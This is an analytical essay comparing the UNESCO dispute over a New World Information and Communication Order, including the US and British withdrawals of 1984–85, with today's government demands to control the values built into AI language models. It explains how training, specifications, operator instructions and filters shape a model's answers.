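# The New World Information Order Debate and Today's Demands for Culturally Sovereign AI

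## What was disputed at UNESCO and what is disputed about AI

The New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO) was a demand by newly independent states in the 1970s and 1980s for a fairer international flow of news and culture, made mainly at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Western governments and publishers saw it as a licence for censorship, and the United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, followed by Britain a year later. A similar argument has now begun over artificial intelligence. Most of the leading language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions) come from a handful of American and Chinese companies, and governments elsewhere have started to ask who decides what those models treat as fair, polite or unsayable. Some want to decide this themselves through culturally sovereign AI, meaning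 AI whose values are set or approved by a nation or region instead of a foreign company or state.

### UNESCO, its votes and its dues

Governments founded UNESCO in London in November 1945 to build peace through cooperation in education, science and culture. Its main policy-making body is the General Conference, where delegates from every member state meet every two years. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the 1945 text with its later amendments, gives each state one vote there. Most questions need a simple majority, while an international convention needs two thirds. In either case, a member state need only submit the adopted text to its own authorities within a year, and they decide what to do with it. The constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in members' domestic matters. UNESCO therefore never had the power to license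 reporters or close newspapers, but it could endorse one idea of what the press is for, and governments could cite that endorsement at home.

Members' contributions, unlike their votes, depend on their wealth. The United Nations, for example, uses a formula that takes into account national income, population, external debt and other factors, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). Shares of its regular budget range from 0.001% to 22%, and the least developed countries pay no more than 0.01%. At UNESCO in 1984, the United States owed 25% of all members' contributions, or $86.2 million for the two-year budget, but had one vote among 161, the same as Saint Vincent.

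Those figures come from *Improvements Needed In UNESCO’S Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which also traced how voting power had shifted. In 1946 UNESCO had 28 members, 11 of them from Western Europe and North America. By 1984 the Western group had 28 of the 161 seats, and the African and Arab states had 62. Seventeen African countries joined in 1960 alone, and GAO dated the end of Western dominance to that year. Together, the African, Arab, Asian and Latin American members had 122 votes, more than the two thirds needed to pass a budget. In practice, delegates usually avoided a vote. They adopted most of the 150 resolutions of 1980 by consensus, meaning that states with objections chose not to force one.

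A state that dislikes the results can leave UNESCO, and its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after it gives notice. The United States gave notice in December 1983, so its membership ended at the close of 1984. It gave notice again on 22 July 2025, as Akers (2025) reported in *Trump pulls US out of ‘woke’ Unesco*, and its membership ends on 31 December 2026.

### News agencies, free flow and the Non-Aligned demand

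A news agency keeps reporters in many cities and sells their stories and pictures to newspapers and broadcasters, few of which can afford many correspondents. *The Warsaw Declaration on News Agencies* (1996), from the International Press Institute (IPI), a press-freedom association, notes that much of what the public reads and hears starts with these agencies. In the 1970s four agencies dominated the international trade: Associated Press and United Press International in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse in France. An editor in East Africa who wanted news from West Africa might well have to buy it from London or Paris.

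They sold it under the principle of the free flow of information, which held that news and ideas should cross borders without government restriction. The principle entered diplomacy just after the Second World War, when UNESCO's founders charged the new agency with promoting "the free flow of ideas by word and image". Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to seek, receive and impart information "through any media and regardless of frontiers". American publishers and agencies also had commercial reasons to like the principle.

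The same documents also contain the beginnings of a counter-argument. UNESCO's constitution bars interference in domestic matters in order to preserve the "fruitful diversity" of its members' cultures. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration limits how people may use their rights, and in 1985 the UN General Assembly cited it alongside Article 19 in a resolution on information. Both sides in the information order debate could therefore draw on existing principles.

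The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states, mostly former colonies, that joined neither Cold War bloc, took up the issue of news after that of trade. John Reinhardt, who had been US ambassador to UNESCO's 1978 conference, described the sequence to Congress (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *UNESCO and Freedom of Information*, 1979). These states declared political independence from the blocs at Bandung in 1955, asserted themselves economically at the UN in 1974, when the General Assembly declared a "new international economic order", and insisted on cultural integrity at their 1976 summit in Sri Lanka. In *The New International Economic Order*, a study for UNESCO, Pavlic and Hamelink (1985) treated the information order as the necessary counterpart of the economic one. They complained that some media professionals had reduced the whole project to the role and freedom of the press. They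 emphasized computers and telecommunications instead, arguing that whoever controls that technology controls how a society makes its decisions.

The movement also started its own pool through which national news agencies could share stories. *The Creation of the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool*, a history of the scheme, explains that it was meant to let non-aligned countries exchange news about each other without relying on the big global agencies.

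In December 1978 the UN General Assembly called for "a new, more just and more effective world information and communication order", based on free circulation and "better-balanced dissemination". American negotiators helped shape that wording because, Reinhardt explained, "more just and more effective" implied improving the existing order, while others wanted a break with it. He also told Congress of broad agreement that poor countries depended on rich ones for their information. The dispute was over what to do about it. One camp wanted to write down duties for the world's press, to be enforced by states or international bodies. The American camp wanted to build more newsrooms and transmitters in the countries that lacked them.

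### Where a model gets its values

An editor who buys an agency story can cut or reject it before readers see it, but a language model writes a new answer for each user, so nobody can review its answers in advance. Control has to be applied earlier, while developers are making the model, or through software around it. This control applies to the value target, the set of values, norms and limits that people train or instruct a model to follow.

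Countries differ sharply on how people may speak about a monarchy. Thai law punishes insults to the king, queen, heir or regent with three to fifteen years in prison, while in Britain or Sweden anyone may call for a republic. If a student in Bangkok asks a chatbot whether Thailand should keep its king, the chatbot's answer takes shape in five stages.

A developer first gathers trillions of words from web pages, books and forums, and the model learns by predicting which fragment of text comes next. At this stage it learns how people write about kings, roughly in proportion to how much they have written, and nobody teaches it an opinion about them. Thai is a small share of the text. The law has shaped that share, since publishing criticism of the palace inside Thailand is dangerous, and so has the Thai language, which has a separate vocabulary for speaking about royalty. The same model may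 therefore sound reverent in Thai and casual in English before anyone has decided how it should sound. The developer controls the mix of text, but publishers and archives control some of the sources, and a government can influence those through copyright law, what it digitises and what it has let people print.

People do make decisions in post-training. A model trained only on bulk text can continue a passage but has no consistent way of answering or refusing. The developer shows it sample answers, then has people or other models compare its replies and pick the better one. A scoring program learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the model towards replies that score well. If the raters keep preferring a reply that lays out the case for and against monarchy over one that recommends a republic, the model learns to be even-handed, probably on many other subjects too. If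 the raters must mark down anything disrespectful, it learns to deflect. Only the developer of a closed model, or customers given limited access, can do this. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a university or ministry with fairly modest computing power can redo the post-training with its own raters.

Several developers now use a written specification to set out what raters should prefer. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document might tell the model to present the main views on a contested political question without choosing between them, or to respect local law. Those two instructions conflict when the model answers the Bangkok student's question. The document affects the model's answers only because raters and grading programs score them against it, and because some models learn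 to consult it as they reason. Companies currently write these documents, but a government could demand a clause, insist on approving the text, or commission its own. Of the five stages, this is the easiest for outsiders to read, so diplomats are most likely to argue over it.

An operator, meaning a business or agency that offers a product running on somebody else's model, can also write standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users normally do not see them. A Bangkok bank would tell its assistant to discuss only banking, and an education ministry might tell its tutor to use the royal vocabulary and decline questions about the succession. Operators control these instructions within the developer's limits, and a state can influence the operators on its own territory through ordinary licensing and procurement.

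Output filters, which come last, are separate programs that check the question or the finished answer and block whatever falls into a forbidden category. The student gets a stock apology. The filter does not change the model, so if the company switches it off for users in Stockholm, they get the answer the student was denied. Whoever runs the service controls the filter, as does any government that can give that company orders.

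Controls applied at later stages tend to take fewer resources but be cruder. A filter can stop a model from criticising the Thai king, but it cannot teach the model what Thais have argued about their monarchy for the past century if the training text hardly covered it. A state with no AI laboratory can still forbid answers, but to shape them it needs influence over post-training, and possibly over the bulk training text as well.

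### Four things that go by the name of AI sovereignty

Officials and companies use "AI sovereignty" for several ambitions, and broad definitions do little to separate them. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. He divides the field into eight layers, from energy and computing capacity to data, models and safety frameworks. None of the eight is the value target, although several affect it. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, found that the meaning varies by region. It refers to the protection of personal data in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and, in smaller economies, the fear that a foreign supplier might cut them off.

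Control over AI can mean four different things. Control of hardware means owning the chips, data centres and power supply. Control of data means deciding where a country's records are stored and who may train on them. Control of the model means that a country's own institutions hold the weights and no outsider can withdraw them. Control of the value target means deciding how the model should answer the student in Bangkok.

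A country can have one of these without the others. A government could keep its citizens' records at home and run an American model in its own data centre, but a team in San Francisco would still have chosen the tone of the model's answers about kings. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic-language model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built. Hardware is the hardest of the four to bring under national control. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) judge that almost no country can be self-sufficient across the whole chain, from minerals to applications. The value target can cost far less. Gordon reports that Votee AI, a Hong Kong firm, trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000.

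The 1970s demand also had a hardware side, covering radio frequencies, satellite orbits and the location of computer databases, but UNESCO split over content and who might set the rules for it. Today's counterpart is the value target, and from here on "culturally sovereign AI" means control of that target. Chips, data and ownership matter here only where they determine who has that control. Tanner and colleagues list this cultural motive as one of four that drive governments, alongside security, economic gain and influence over international rules. They cite Singapore's SEA-LION project, which aims partly to escape a "West Coast American bias".

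### Timeline of the two disputes

- **1945:** Governments adopt UNESCO's constitution in London.
- **1948:** The UN General Assembly adopts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with Article 19.
- **1960:** Seventeen African states join UNESCO.
- **1973:** Non-Aligned leaders meet in Algiers and prepare the demand for a new economic order.
- **1976:** The Non-Aligned summit in Colombo and UNESCO's conference in Nairobi launch the new information order.
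- **1977:** UNESCO sets up a commission on communication under the Irish Nobel laureate Seán MacBride.
- **1978:** UNESCO adopts a declaration on the mass media on 28 November, a text that the UN General Assembly's *Questions relating to information* later recalled.
- **1980:** The MacBride Commission publishes its report, *Many Voices, One World*.
- **1984–85:** The United States leaves UNESCO, then Britain.
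- **1997 and 2003:** Britain returns, then the United States.
- **2010:** China sets out its policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a white paper.
- **2017 and 2023:** The United States withdraws a second time and comes back.
- **July 2025:** Washington gives notice to UNESCO and, a day later, publishes a plan to make American AI the world's standard.
- **February 2026:** India, a leader in sovereign AI projects, hosts the AI Impact Summit.
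- **September 2026:** UNESCO's chief offers the agency as a moderator in the global debate on AI risk, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026).
- **31 December 2026:** The third American departure takes effect.

Three positions recur in both disputes. Supporters of national control hold that a people whose news or AI comes from abroad will come to see itself as foreigners see it, and that its own state and institutions should therefore set the terms. Supporters of free flow and shared models answer that a government with power over content will use it against its critics, and that the way to reduce dependence is to add more voices and capacity, without needing anyone's permission. Supporters of control by the public trust neither governments nor companies to decide, and want citizens, users and affected communities to do so.

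## How the dispute at UNESCO ran, and why the United States and Britain left

### From Algiers to Nairobi, 1973–1976

Non-Aligned heads of state first took up the news business at their summit in Algiers in September 1973. They spent most of their time on trade and raw materials, but they also agreed that imperialism worked through culture as well as economics, and they wanted developing countries to reorganise the communication channels they had inherited from colonial rule. Officials built on this at a symposium in Tunis in March 1976, where they called for a new international order in information. In July, Non-Aligned ministers met in New Delhi to settle how a pool of their news agencies would work.

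Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, spoke at the New Delhi meeting. *Contesting Freedom of Information* (Cong, 2022), a legal history of the movement, quotes her complaint that the media of powerful countries wanted to portray the governments of their former colonies as "inept and corrupt". Her government had been censoring Indian newspapers for a year under emergency rule, which weakened her case with Western editors. In August the heads of state met in Colombo and declared that a new order in information was as vital as a new economic one.

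UNESCO had begun its own discussion two years earlier, at its 1974 General Conference. According to Cong, delegates acknowledged that "a handful of countries" dominated international exchanges while most others had little chance to draw attention to their problems. They also elected a new Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, a former education minister of Senegal and the first black African to head a UN agency.

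At the same conference, the majority shut Israel out of a regional working group, accusing it of altering the historical features of Jerusalem during archaeological digs, Time magazine later reported. Congress stopped paying the American contribution, a quarter of UNESCO's budget. M'Bow covered the gap by borrowing from oil-exporting states, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within*. UNESCO readmitted Israel to the group in 1976, and American money returned in 1977. The episode showed Washington that its contribution gave it some influence over UNESCO.

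The next General Conference, held in Nairobi in the autumn of 1976, considered a draft declaration on the mass media that Western governments found intolerable. M'Bow set up a small drafting and negotiating group to handle such texts before they reached a vote, and the conference sent the declaration back for another two years' work. It also asked him to review the whole field of communication, which led to the MacBride Commission.

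### The Mass Media Declaration, 1970–1978

The declaration began with the Soviet bloc, before the Non-Aligned countries had their own programme. In 1970 Byelorussia, a Soviet republic with its own seat at the UN, persuaded the General Conference to condemn the use of the media for war propaganda and racial hatred. Two years later the conference asked for a draft declaration on the principles governing "the use of the mass media" for peace and against racism and apartheid. Few delegates could object to those aims, but there was trouble over who would ensure that newspapers served them.

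In the draft that reached Nairobi, one article made states responsible for the international activities of all mass media under their jurisdiction. A government can be responsible for what a newspaper prints abroad only if it has some control over the newspaper. The Soviet government already had that control, but the American and British governments would have had to acquire it or be permanently in breach of the article.

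The drafts also covered the right of correction, which would let people wronged by a report have their reply heard. A 1952 UN convention already let a government send a correction to another government, which had to pass it on to the press, but few states had joined. Western publishers feared that a stronger version would force them to print replies from foreign ministries. The dispute also involved Israel. At a meeting of government experts in December 1975, the majority inserted a reference to the UN resolution that had just equated Zionism with racism, and the United States and other Western delegations walked out.

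Negotiators removed most of this before the General Conference of 1978 in Paris. The title of the finished text, UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution of the Mass Media* (1978), has the softer word "contribution" where delegates had asked for "use" in 1972. Negotiators dropped the article on state responsibility and any enforceable right of correction. The text merely calls it important that the media carry the views of people who believe that published information has seriously harmed their efforts for peace or human rights. It leaves codes of ethics to professional organisations and asks that journalists have freedom to report and the fullest possible access to information. It keeps the phrase "free flow" and joins it to "a wider and better balanced dissemination of information".

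Delegates, including those from the United States, adopted the declaration by consensus. It needed no ratification and was not binding. Critics had reason to dislike even the final text, because it still listed causes that the media ought to serve, and a government that wanted to discipline its own press could quote it. The sponsors could probably have won a vote on a harsher text, but they seem to have wanted Western agreement more, since the newsrooms, training and transmitters they were asking for would have to come largely from Western countries.

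### The MacBride Commission and the resolution of 1980

M'Bow gave the review to sixteen people under Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister who had won both the Nobel and the Lenin peace prizes. They included Elie Abel, an American journalism professor; Sergei Losev, who ran the Soviet news agency TASS; Hubert Beuve-Méry, the founder of *Le Monde*; the novelist Gabriel García Márquez; and Mustapha Masmoudi of Tunisia, the information order's best-known advocate. Their views were too far apart for them to produce a report that fully backed either side.

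Their report, *Many Voices, One World*, appeared in 1980 with 82 recommendations. The commissioners called for an end to censorship and for all countries to admit foreign correspondents. MacBride had wanted a special protected status for journalists, but his colleagues declined to recommend one because somebody would then have to decide who counted as a journalist, which would amount to licensing. The commissioners also criticised concentrated ownership and preferred non-commercial media when countries expanded their systems. Abel recorded his objection that the commission had seen no evidence that commercial considerations necessarily did harm. Losev objected to the passage on censorship because he thought each state should settle the matter under its own laws.

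The General Conference took up the report in Belgrade that autumn. It thanked the commission and asked governments to study the recommendations, without adopting them. The delegates then wrote down, for the first time, what the new order might consist of. The United Nations circulated the conference's communication resolutions to the General Assembly later that year. The new order, they agreed, "could be based" on eleven considerations, among others:

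1. ending the imbalances and inequalities of the present situation;
2. ending the harmful effects of certain monopolies, public or private, and of excessive concentration;
3. clearing away whatever blocks free and more balanced flow, within countries or between them;
4. a plurality of sources and channels;
5. freedom of the press and of information;
6. freedom for journalists, "a freedom inseparable from responsibility";
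7. the capacity of developing countries to improve their own media through equipment, training and infrastructure;
8. a sincere will among developed countries to help them;
9. respect for each people's cultural identity, and for each nation's right to tell the world about its interests and values;
10. the right of all peoples to take part in international exchanges on equal terms;
11. respect for everyone's right, whether as individuals, as ethnic or social groups or as the general public, to reach sources of information and play an active part in communication.

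The text won general consent because almost everyone could find a clause in it to like. American editors could point to the fifth item, while a minister of information could point to the ninth, or to the word "responsibility" in the sixth, and ask who would judge it. The list does not rank the items and gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

Press coverage gave many American readers a different impression of the resolution. Time reported that the majority at Belgrade had wanted to license journalists, establish an international code of press ethics and increase government control of content, and that UNESCO had backed off under Western pressure while still allotting $16 million to study media reforms. Some governments certainly did want such measures, but the resolution's text contains none of them.

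The US National Commission for UNESCO mainly stressed the difference between what governments had proposed and what UNESCO had adopted. Congress had created the commission in 1946 as an advisory body to link the agency with American schools, scientists and media. *IPC Meeting on UNESCO, November 9, 1984, 2:00 P.M* (Hill, 1984) called officials to a review of American policy, and the file for the meeting includes an advisory that the commission's three vice-chairs had published in June. They wrote that no UNESCO resolution on communication, and no statement by the Director-General, had advocated licensing, codes of conduct or censorship. The vice-chairs were campaigning to keep the United States in UNESCO, but the State Department had told Congress much the same in February 1983, when it said that UNESCO had "debated but not implemented" policies hostile to a free press.

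The proposal closest to licensing journalists came from a consultant, who suggested an international commission to protect journalists and issue them identity cards. He wrote it for a meeting in Paris in February 1981. Western press organisations attacked the plan, and UNESCO dropped it. In May the same organisations responded with their own declaration at Talloires in France. Congress also responded, with a law that would stop American funding if UNESCO took certain steps to restrict the press.

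### The conferences of 1982 and 1983

Over the next two years the United States won most of the arguments about the press. A special General Conference in late 1982 approved UNESCO's plan for 1984–89 by consensus, after American negotiators obtained several changes. Delegates recognised the press's "watchdog" role against abuses of power and named censorship and self-censorship as limits on freedom of information. They also removed a call for international attention to the content of news and extended support for "national press agencies" to private ones. James Phillips, who had run the State Department's office for communications and UNESCO affairs, said his side had gone "beyond damage control".

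The regular conference of October and November 1983 went better still from the American point of view. The National Commission's vice-chairs counted 49 resolutions on communication and judged 33, including the Western ones, unobjectionable to advocates of a free press. The Soviet Union and East Germany had proposed the worst of the rest but withdrew them before they reached the floor. Delegates agreed to study censorship and the watchdog role of the press, and to treat the new information order as an evolving process instead of a set of rules.

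Edmund Hennelly, a Mobil Oil executive who led the American delegation, went to the conference expecting to support withdrawal but came back calling the meeting "a clear plus for the U.S." Dana Bullen, who attended for the World Press Freedom Committee, told the *New York Times* that there was no assault on the media serious enough to justify leaving. Jean Gerard, the American ambassador to UNESCO, told delegates that they could take pride in the work, but within six weeks she delivered the notice of withdrawal.

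### The notice of 28 December 1983

Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary of state for international organisations, made the case for leaving. He had ordered a review of American membership in June 1983, and in December he sent Secretary of State George Shultz a memo, held in Hill's file, recommending that the United States give notice of withdrawal before the year ended. Newell complained that UNESCO politicised virtually every subject, from Israel and South Africa to disarmament, that it was hostile to the institutions of a free society, "especially a free market and a free press", and that its budget had grown faster than any other in the UN system.

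Newell gave the information order several paragraphs under the heading "Organizing Orwellian 'Freedom'". He called it a real threat to freedom of the press and warned that Washington could hope to win at most an "occasional tactical retreat". He also worried about a code of conduct for multinational companies, which might have covered film, book publishing and television. He dismissed the improvements at the recent conference as probably tactical or temporary.

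Shultz's letter to M'Bow was milder and vaguer. The full English text is in the Reagan Library folder *France (12/26/1983-01/17/1984)*, along with the cable warning the French government, UNESCO's host. Shultz wrote that "trends in the policy, ideological emphasis, budget and management of UNESCO" had led it away from its founding principles and served the political purposes of member states. He mentioned the free flow of information once, near the end, saying that cooperation outside UNESCO need not compromise it. He granted that the recent General Conference had gone fairly well, but argued that if this was the best UNESCO could do, there was little hope of a real return to its principles.

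Officials were blunter in their talking points for the French. They accused UNESCO of pressing for an information order that "directly threatens" a free press, of welcoming pro-Soviet debates, and of promoting collective rights over individual ones. Gerard took the letter to M'Bow's office on 28 December. According to Time, M'Bow barely glanced at it and said he would read it with great interest.

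Other members had left UNESCO complaining of politics before the United States did. *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, a set of official documents from 1984 and 1985, includes M'Bow's list of earlier departures. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia withdrew in 1952 and 1953, when Western states held the majority, and Poland accused UNESCO of becoming "a docile instrument of the cold war". South Africa gave notice in 1955 over UNESCO publications about race, and Portugal in 1971 over resolutions about its African colonies. The three communist states returned in 1954 and Portugal in 1974. The American departure differed mainly in how much funding UNESCO lost.

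The American share of 25% for 1984–85 came to about $43 million a year. Newell's memo put it at $50 million, close to what the country had been paying under the previous budget. M'Bow corrected this in his reply of 18 January 1984, published in Spanish translation with Shultz's letter in *Retiro de Estados Unidos de la UNESCO* (Shultz, 1983). He wrote that the new budget was $56 million lower than the old one and that credits from the strong dollar cut the American bill for the first year to about $25.4 million.

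In his reply to Shultz, M'Bow also addressed politicisation. He argued that UNESCO's debates were bound to reflect governments' views because it was an organisation of states, and that critics were blaming the agency for its members' speeches. He reminded Shultz that the board had consisted of independent intellectuals until 1954, when the United States and other governments changed it so that members spoke for their states. He added that he could find no line in UNESCO's programmes that approved any restriction on the free flow of information.

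### The year of notice

The notice gave both sides twelve months, and American officials disagreed about what the time was for. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote that the president wanted every effort made to achieve meaningful change and would review the decision if concrete changes came. Six days later Newell told reporters that there was "no conceivable way" UNESCO could change enough to keep the United States in, although he left open another review at the end of the year.

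The cable to Paris listed the conditions for a reconsideration, to be shared only if the French asked: procedures to curb "political diversions", better protection for the minority of Western views, and sounder budgeting and evaluation. The list did not include freedom of the press, but protection for the minority would have covered it indirectly, since a Western group able to block resolutions could have blocked any on the press.

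UNESCO responded in May 1984, when its 51-member Executive Board, which supervises the programme between conferences, set up a committee of 13 to propose reforms. In July M'Bow appointed five working groups on management and filled the post of deputy, which had been empty for nearly three years. The board adopted its committee's report by consensus in October. Kroeger (1984) reported in *UNESCO Pullout*, written for the newspaper *Newsday*, that the board accepted the principle of a budget without growth but left room for another $8 million, to which Washington objected. Everyone she spoke to agreed that the American notice had made UNESCO take reform seriously for the first time.

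Congress had meanwhile sent auditors from the General Accounting Office, who worked in Paris from April to July 1984 and interviewed more than 100 staff. They found that M'Bow made most of the substantive decisions and many routine ones himself, including the renewal of 480 to 600 staff contracts a year. Filling a professional post took almost a year on average, so managers bypassed the rules to hire temporary staff. UNESCO had no effective way to tell whether a programme worked. One of M'Bow's own working groups found duplicated activities in 57 of 186 subprogrammes, at an estimated cost of $11.5 million over two years, but M'Bow declined to release the group's findings to the board.

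GAO took no position on whether the United States should leave, but supporters of withdrawal used its audit. Owen Harries, a former Australian ambassador to UNESCO, had joined the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington institute. In its *GAO's UNESCO Report Card* (1984), he gave UNESCO a failing grade and urged the government to go through with its decision to leave. One of his arguments, that a reversal would make the United States look like a "paper tiger", did not depend on UNESCO's conduct.

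Defenders of membership answered that nobody had given reform a fair trial. Maarten Mourik, the Dutch ambassador who coordinated the Western group, told Kroeger that structural changes needed a General Conference, and the next one would not meet until late 1985. The National Commission's three vice-chairs had pointed out that Washington could extend its notice until then. One of them, Leonard Sussman, complained that the government had not given even its closest allies a specific list of grievances. But Newell had sent M'Bow detailed suggestions in July, six months into the year of notice.

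The administration's monitoring panel decided unanimously that no significant reform had taken place, as Harries reported in a second Heritage paper, *UNESCO – Time To Leave* (1984). Newell announced the final decision on 19 December. The United States left at midnight on the 31st but kept an observer mission in Paris. In *The UNESCO Case*, Imber doubts that any evidence from the review year could have convinced the government. Newell's remark at the start of the year supports this view.

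### Britain and Singapore

After the United States gave notice that it would leave, Baroness Young, a Foreign Office minister, explained that Britain had decided, "at least for the time being", to stay and fight for reform from within. Most speakers at a December 1983 meeting of Britain's national commission had wanted the same, because they valued UNESCO as a channel to developing countries. In the spring of 1984, Britain submitted its own list of reforms to the Executive Board.

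By November 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government had changed its mind and announced that Britain would leave at the end of 1985 unless things improved. Mourik thought the British demands were weaker than the American ones because they did not include structural or institutional change. The Foreign Affairs Committee of the House of Commons advised staying. On 5 December 1985 Timothy Raison, the minister for overseas development, whose department ran the aid budget, told the Commons that Britain would leave. He argued that UNESCO's work had become harmfully political, that its management was inefficient and gave poor value for money, and that reform had not gone far enough. The British government cited the press as one example of the harmful politics.

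Singapore gave notice at the same time and left on the same day. Its government said it was leaving because its contribution was too high for what a small country got in return. Singapore tightly controlled its press, so its departure is hard to read as a defence of free reporting.

Other governments shared many of the complaints but stayed. West Germany agreed that reform was urgent, the Netherlands urged Washington not to leave, and Canada announced that it did not intend to follow. France's foreign minister, Claude Cheysson, conceded that UNESCO was guilty of mistakes and excesses, but called an American departure a "terrible and unwarranted blow". All of these countries had free newspapers, and most had large publishing industries. So many Western governments disliked the information order, but most did not think it was a reason to leave.

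### How much the information order had to do with it

The timing counts against the information order as the main cause of the US withdrawal. UNESCO's drafts were most threatening in 1975 and 1976, when they still included the article on state responsibility. The United States stayed and bargained, the article was removed, and it joined the consensus in 1978, 1980 and 1982. It gave notice of withdrawal after the 1983 conference, which its own delegation leader ranked among the least politicised in recent memory. US policy had changed more over those years than UNESCO had. Jimmy Carter's diplomats had been willing to negotiate over the demand for a new information order, while Reagan's officials saw each concession as only a temporary halt in that demand.

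Newell's answer was that the majority would always bring the plan back, so a good year proved nothing and it was sensible to leave before a bad one. That argument is consistent, but no conference could have refuted it. It also does not account for the fact that American negotiators had been winning and would no longer be present when the plan came back.

Most of the people who followed the press debate closely wanted the United States to stay. Freedom House, the New York organisation that monitors political liberties, had criticised UNESCO's communication projects for years under Sussman, its director. While Reagan's review was still under way, its president and executive committee urged him to remain a full member and to "expand and intensify" American participation. The American Newspaper Publishers Association warned that withdrawal would almost certainly encourage governments that wanted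 to restrict the press, and would accept an exit only in concert with like-minded members. It is odd that the administration overruled organisations that defended journalists if that was also its own main purpose.

By contrast, editorials in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* all approved the decision, according to Harries, as did Walter Mondale, who became Reagan's Democratic opponent in 1984. The National News Council, a press-monitoring group, had examined 448 news reports and 206 editorials on UNESCO's Belgrade conference. Communication was the central topic, most of the editorials were hostile, and none of the stories dealt with the agency's basic work on literacy, monuments or science. The dispute over the information order thus did much to make withdrawal easy at home, however much or little it influenced the State Department.

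The department's account fits that reading. William Harley, its communications consultant, prepared a set of questions and answers in February 1984, which appeared in Spanish alongside Shultz's letter. He wrote that discontent with UNESCO's communication work was one of the major concerns but not the main reason for leaving. He said officials had considered UNESCO's work as a whole, and communications had received more publicity than any other issue.

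Money and management better explain why the United States left, with some qualifications. Washington wanted no growth in the budget of any UN agency. Newell wrote that only UNESCO had refused, first proposing an increase of 9.7% and then accepting a Nordic compromise of about 2.5%, which he calculated as 3.8% to 5.5% in real terms. The National Commission's vice-chairs, using UNESCO's figures, replied that the labour, health and food agencies had recently received increases of 4%, 12% and 15%. GAO found UNESCO's accounts so unclear that member states had trouble telling how much the budget had grown, or where. It also confirmed that UNESCO was poorly managed, but almost a year after Newell had made up his mind. In 1979 GAO had called UNESCO's planning procedures "unique and forward-looking".

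In 2003, when the United States was about to rejoin UNESCO, the GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets* gave poor management and budget growth as the American reasons for leaving in 1984. It mentioned politics only in a remark about the 1970s and did not mention the press. Some of this was probably simplification, since management was the complaint that UNESCO could be shown to have fixed.

Israel mattered less than many people assumed at the time. Newell told reporters the day after the United States gave notice that "UNESCO has behaved well on that question", and in February 1984 he told Congress that it was no reason for the withdrawal. His private memo was harsher and described anti-Israel attitudes as deeply rooted. But Israel's government had argued against the American exit, fearing it would lose its protector, and Newell advised that the Israelis would "swallow hard". An administration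 acting for Israel would hardly have ignored what Israel wanted. The 1974 dispute did have an effect, though, because it got Congress used to the idea of cutting off UNESCO's funding.

Cold War rivalry shaped the whole American case against UNESCO. Newell saw a pro-Soviet bias in its work on disarmament and Soviet ideas in its talk of "collective rights", and he objected to its support for the Palestine Liberation Organization and African liberation movements. Staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee reviewed these charges in February 1984. They found that the programmes the State Department called politicised accounted for about $2 million out of $186 million, and they judged the grounds "extraordinarily weak". Anti-Soviet officials also disagreed about whether leaving would help the Soviet Union. The Department of Education warned that withdrawal would "abandon the field to the Soviet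 Union". Time's *UNESCO Farewell* (1984) reported that Gerard was happy to let Moscow, the next largest contributor with 12%, pay for what she called UNESCO's most objectionable programmes.

Most of these complaints applied to the UN as a whole, but the administration did not leave the UN. UNESCO was the agency it could do without. Newell's review found no major activity of direct value that Americans could not get some other way, and he expected an exit to have a "salutary effect" on the agencies that remained. Few of the people he consulted agreed. Thirteen federal agencies and dozens of embassies answered his review, and a State Department official admitted in May 1984 that no embassy or consulate had recommended withdrawal. The National Science Foundation judged that the benefits "clearly" justified staying.

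Domestic politics partly explains why the decision differed from that advice. James Scheuer, the New York Democrat who had prompted the GAO audit, told Kroeger that the exit was a way of "throwing a pound of raw meat to the radical right". Scheuer had read the audit by then and still thought the decision was correct.

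## The case for national control

After the United States left UNESCO, newspapers in Africa and Asia still bought much of their foreign news from the same four Western agencies. The governments that wanted a new information order had lost their best forum, but nobody had disproved their complaint that poor countries depended on rich ones for information, which even American diplomats had accepted. Governments now make a similar complaint about AI.

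### What the advocates complained about

The Swedish media scholar Ulla Carlsson lists the imbalance in news first among the third world's complaints in the 1970s and describes the flow as virtually one-way. The four Western agencies dominated the news passing between rich and poor countries and supplied much of what poor countries learned about each other. The Soviet agency TASS was a fifth large agency, but the advocates mostly criticized the Western ones.

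Cong notes that it also cost much less to send a message from New Delhi to London than to Kabul, although London is nearly 7,000 kilometres away and Kabul about 1,000. Advocates saw this as a relic of empire, because the colonial powers had built their networks to connect each colony with the imperial capital and had little reason to connect neighbours. Some of the difference may have come from volume, since busy routes are cheaper to run, but the London route was busy because of the empire.

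The advocates objected to the content of the agencies' news as well as its volume. The MacBride Commission found that Western media companies commonly defined news as whatever was interesting and out of the ordinary. Narinder Aggarwala, a journalist working for the UN Development Programme, complained that this left out "process-oriented news". The definition covers a flood or a coup but excludes an irrigation scheme that takes ten years to finish. British readers could therefore get a grim picture of Kenya even if nobody in London disliked the country. Some advocates added that such coverage discouraged people in poor countries and worsened those countries' terms of trade. Indira Gandhi told the information ministers in New Delhi, "We want to hear Africans on events in Africa".

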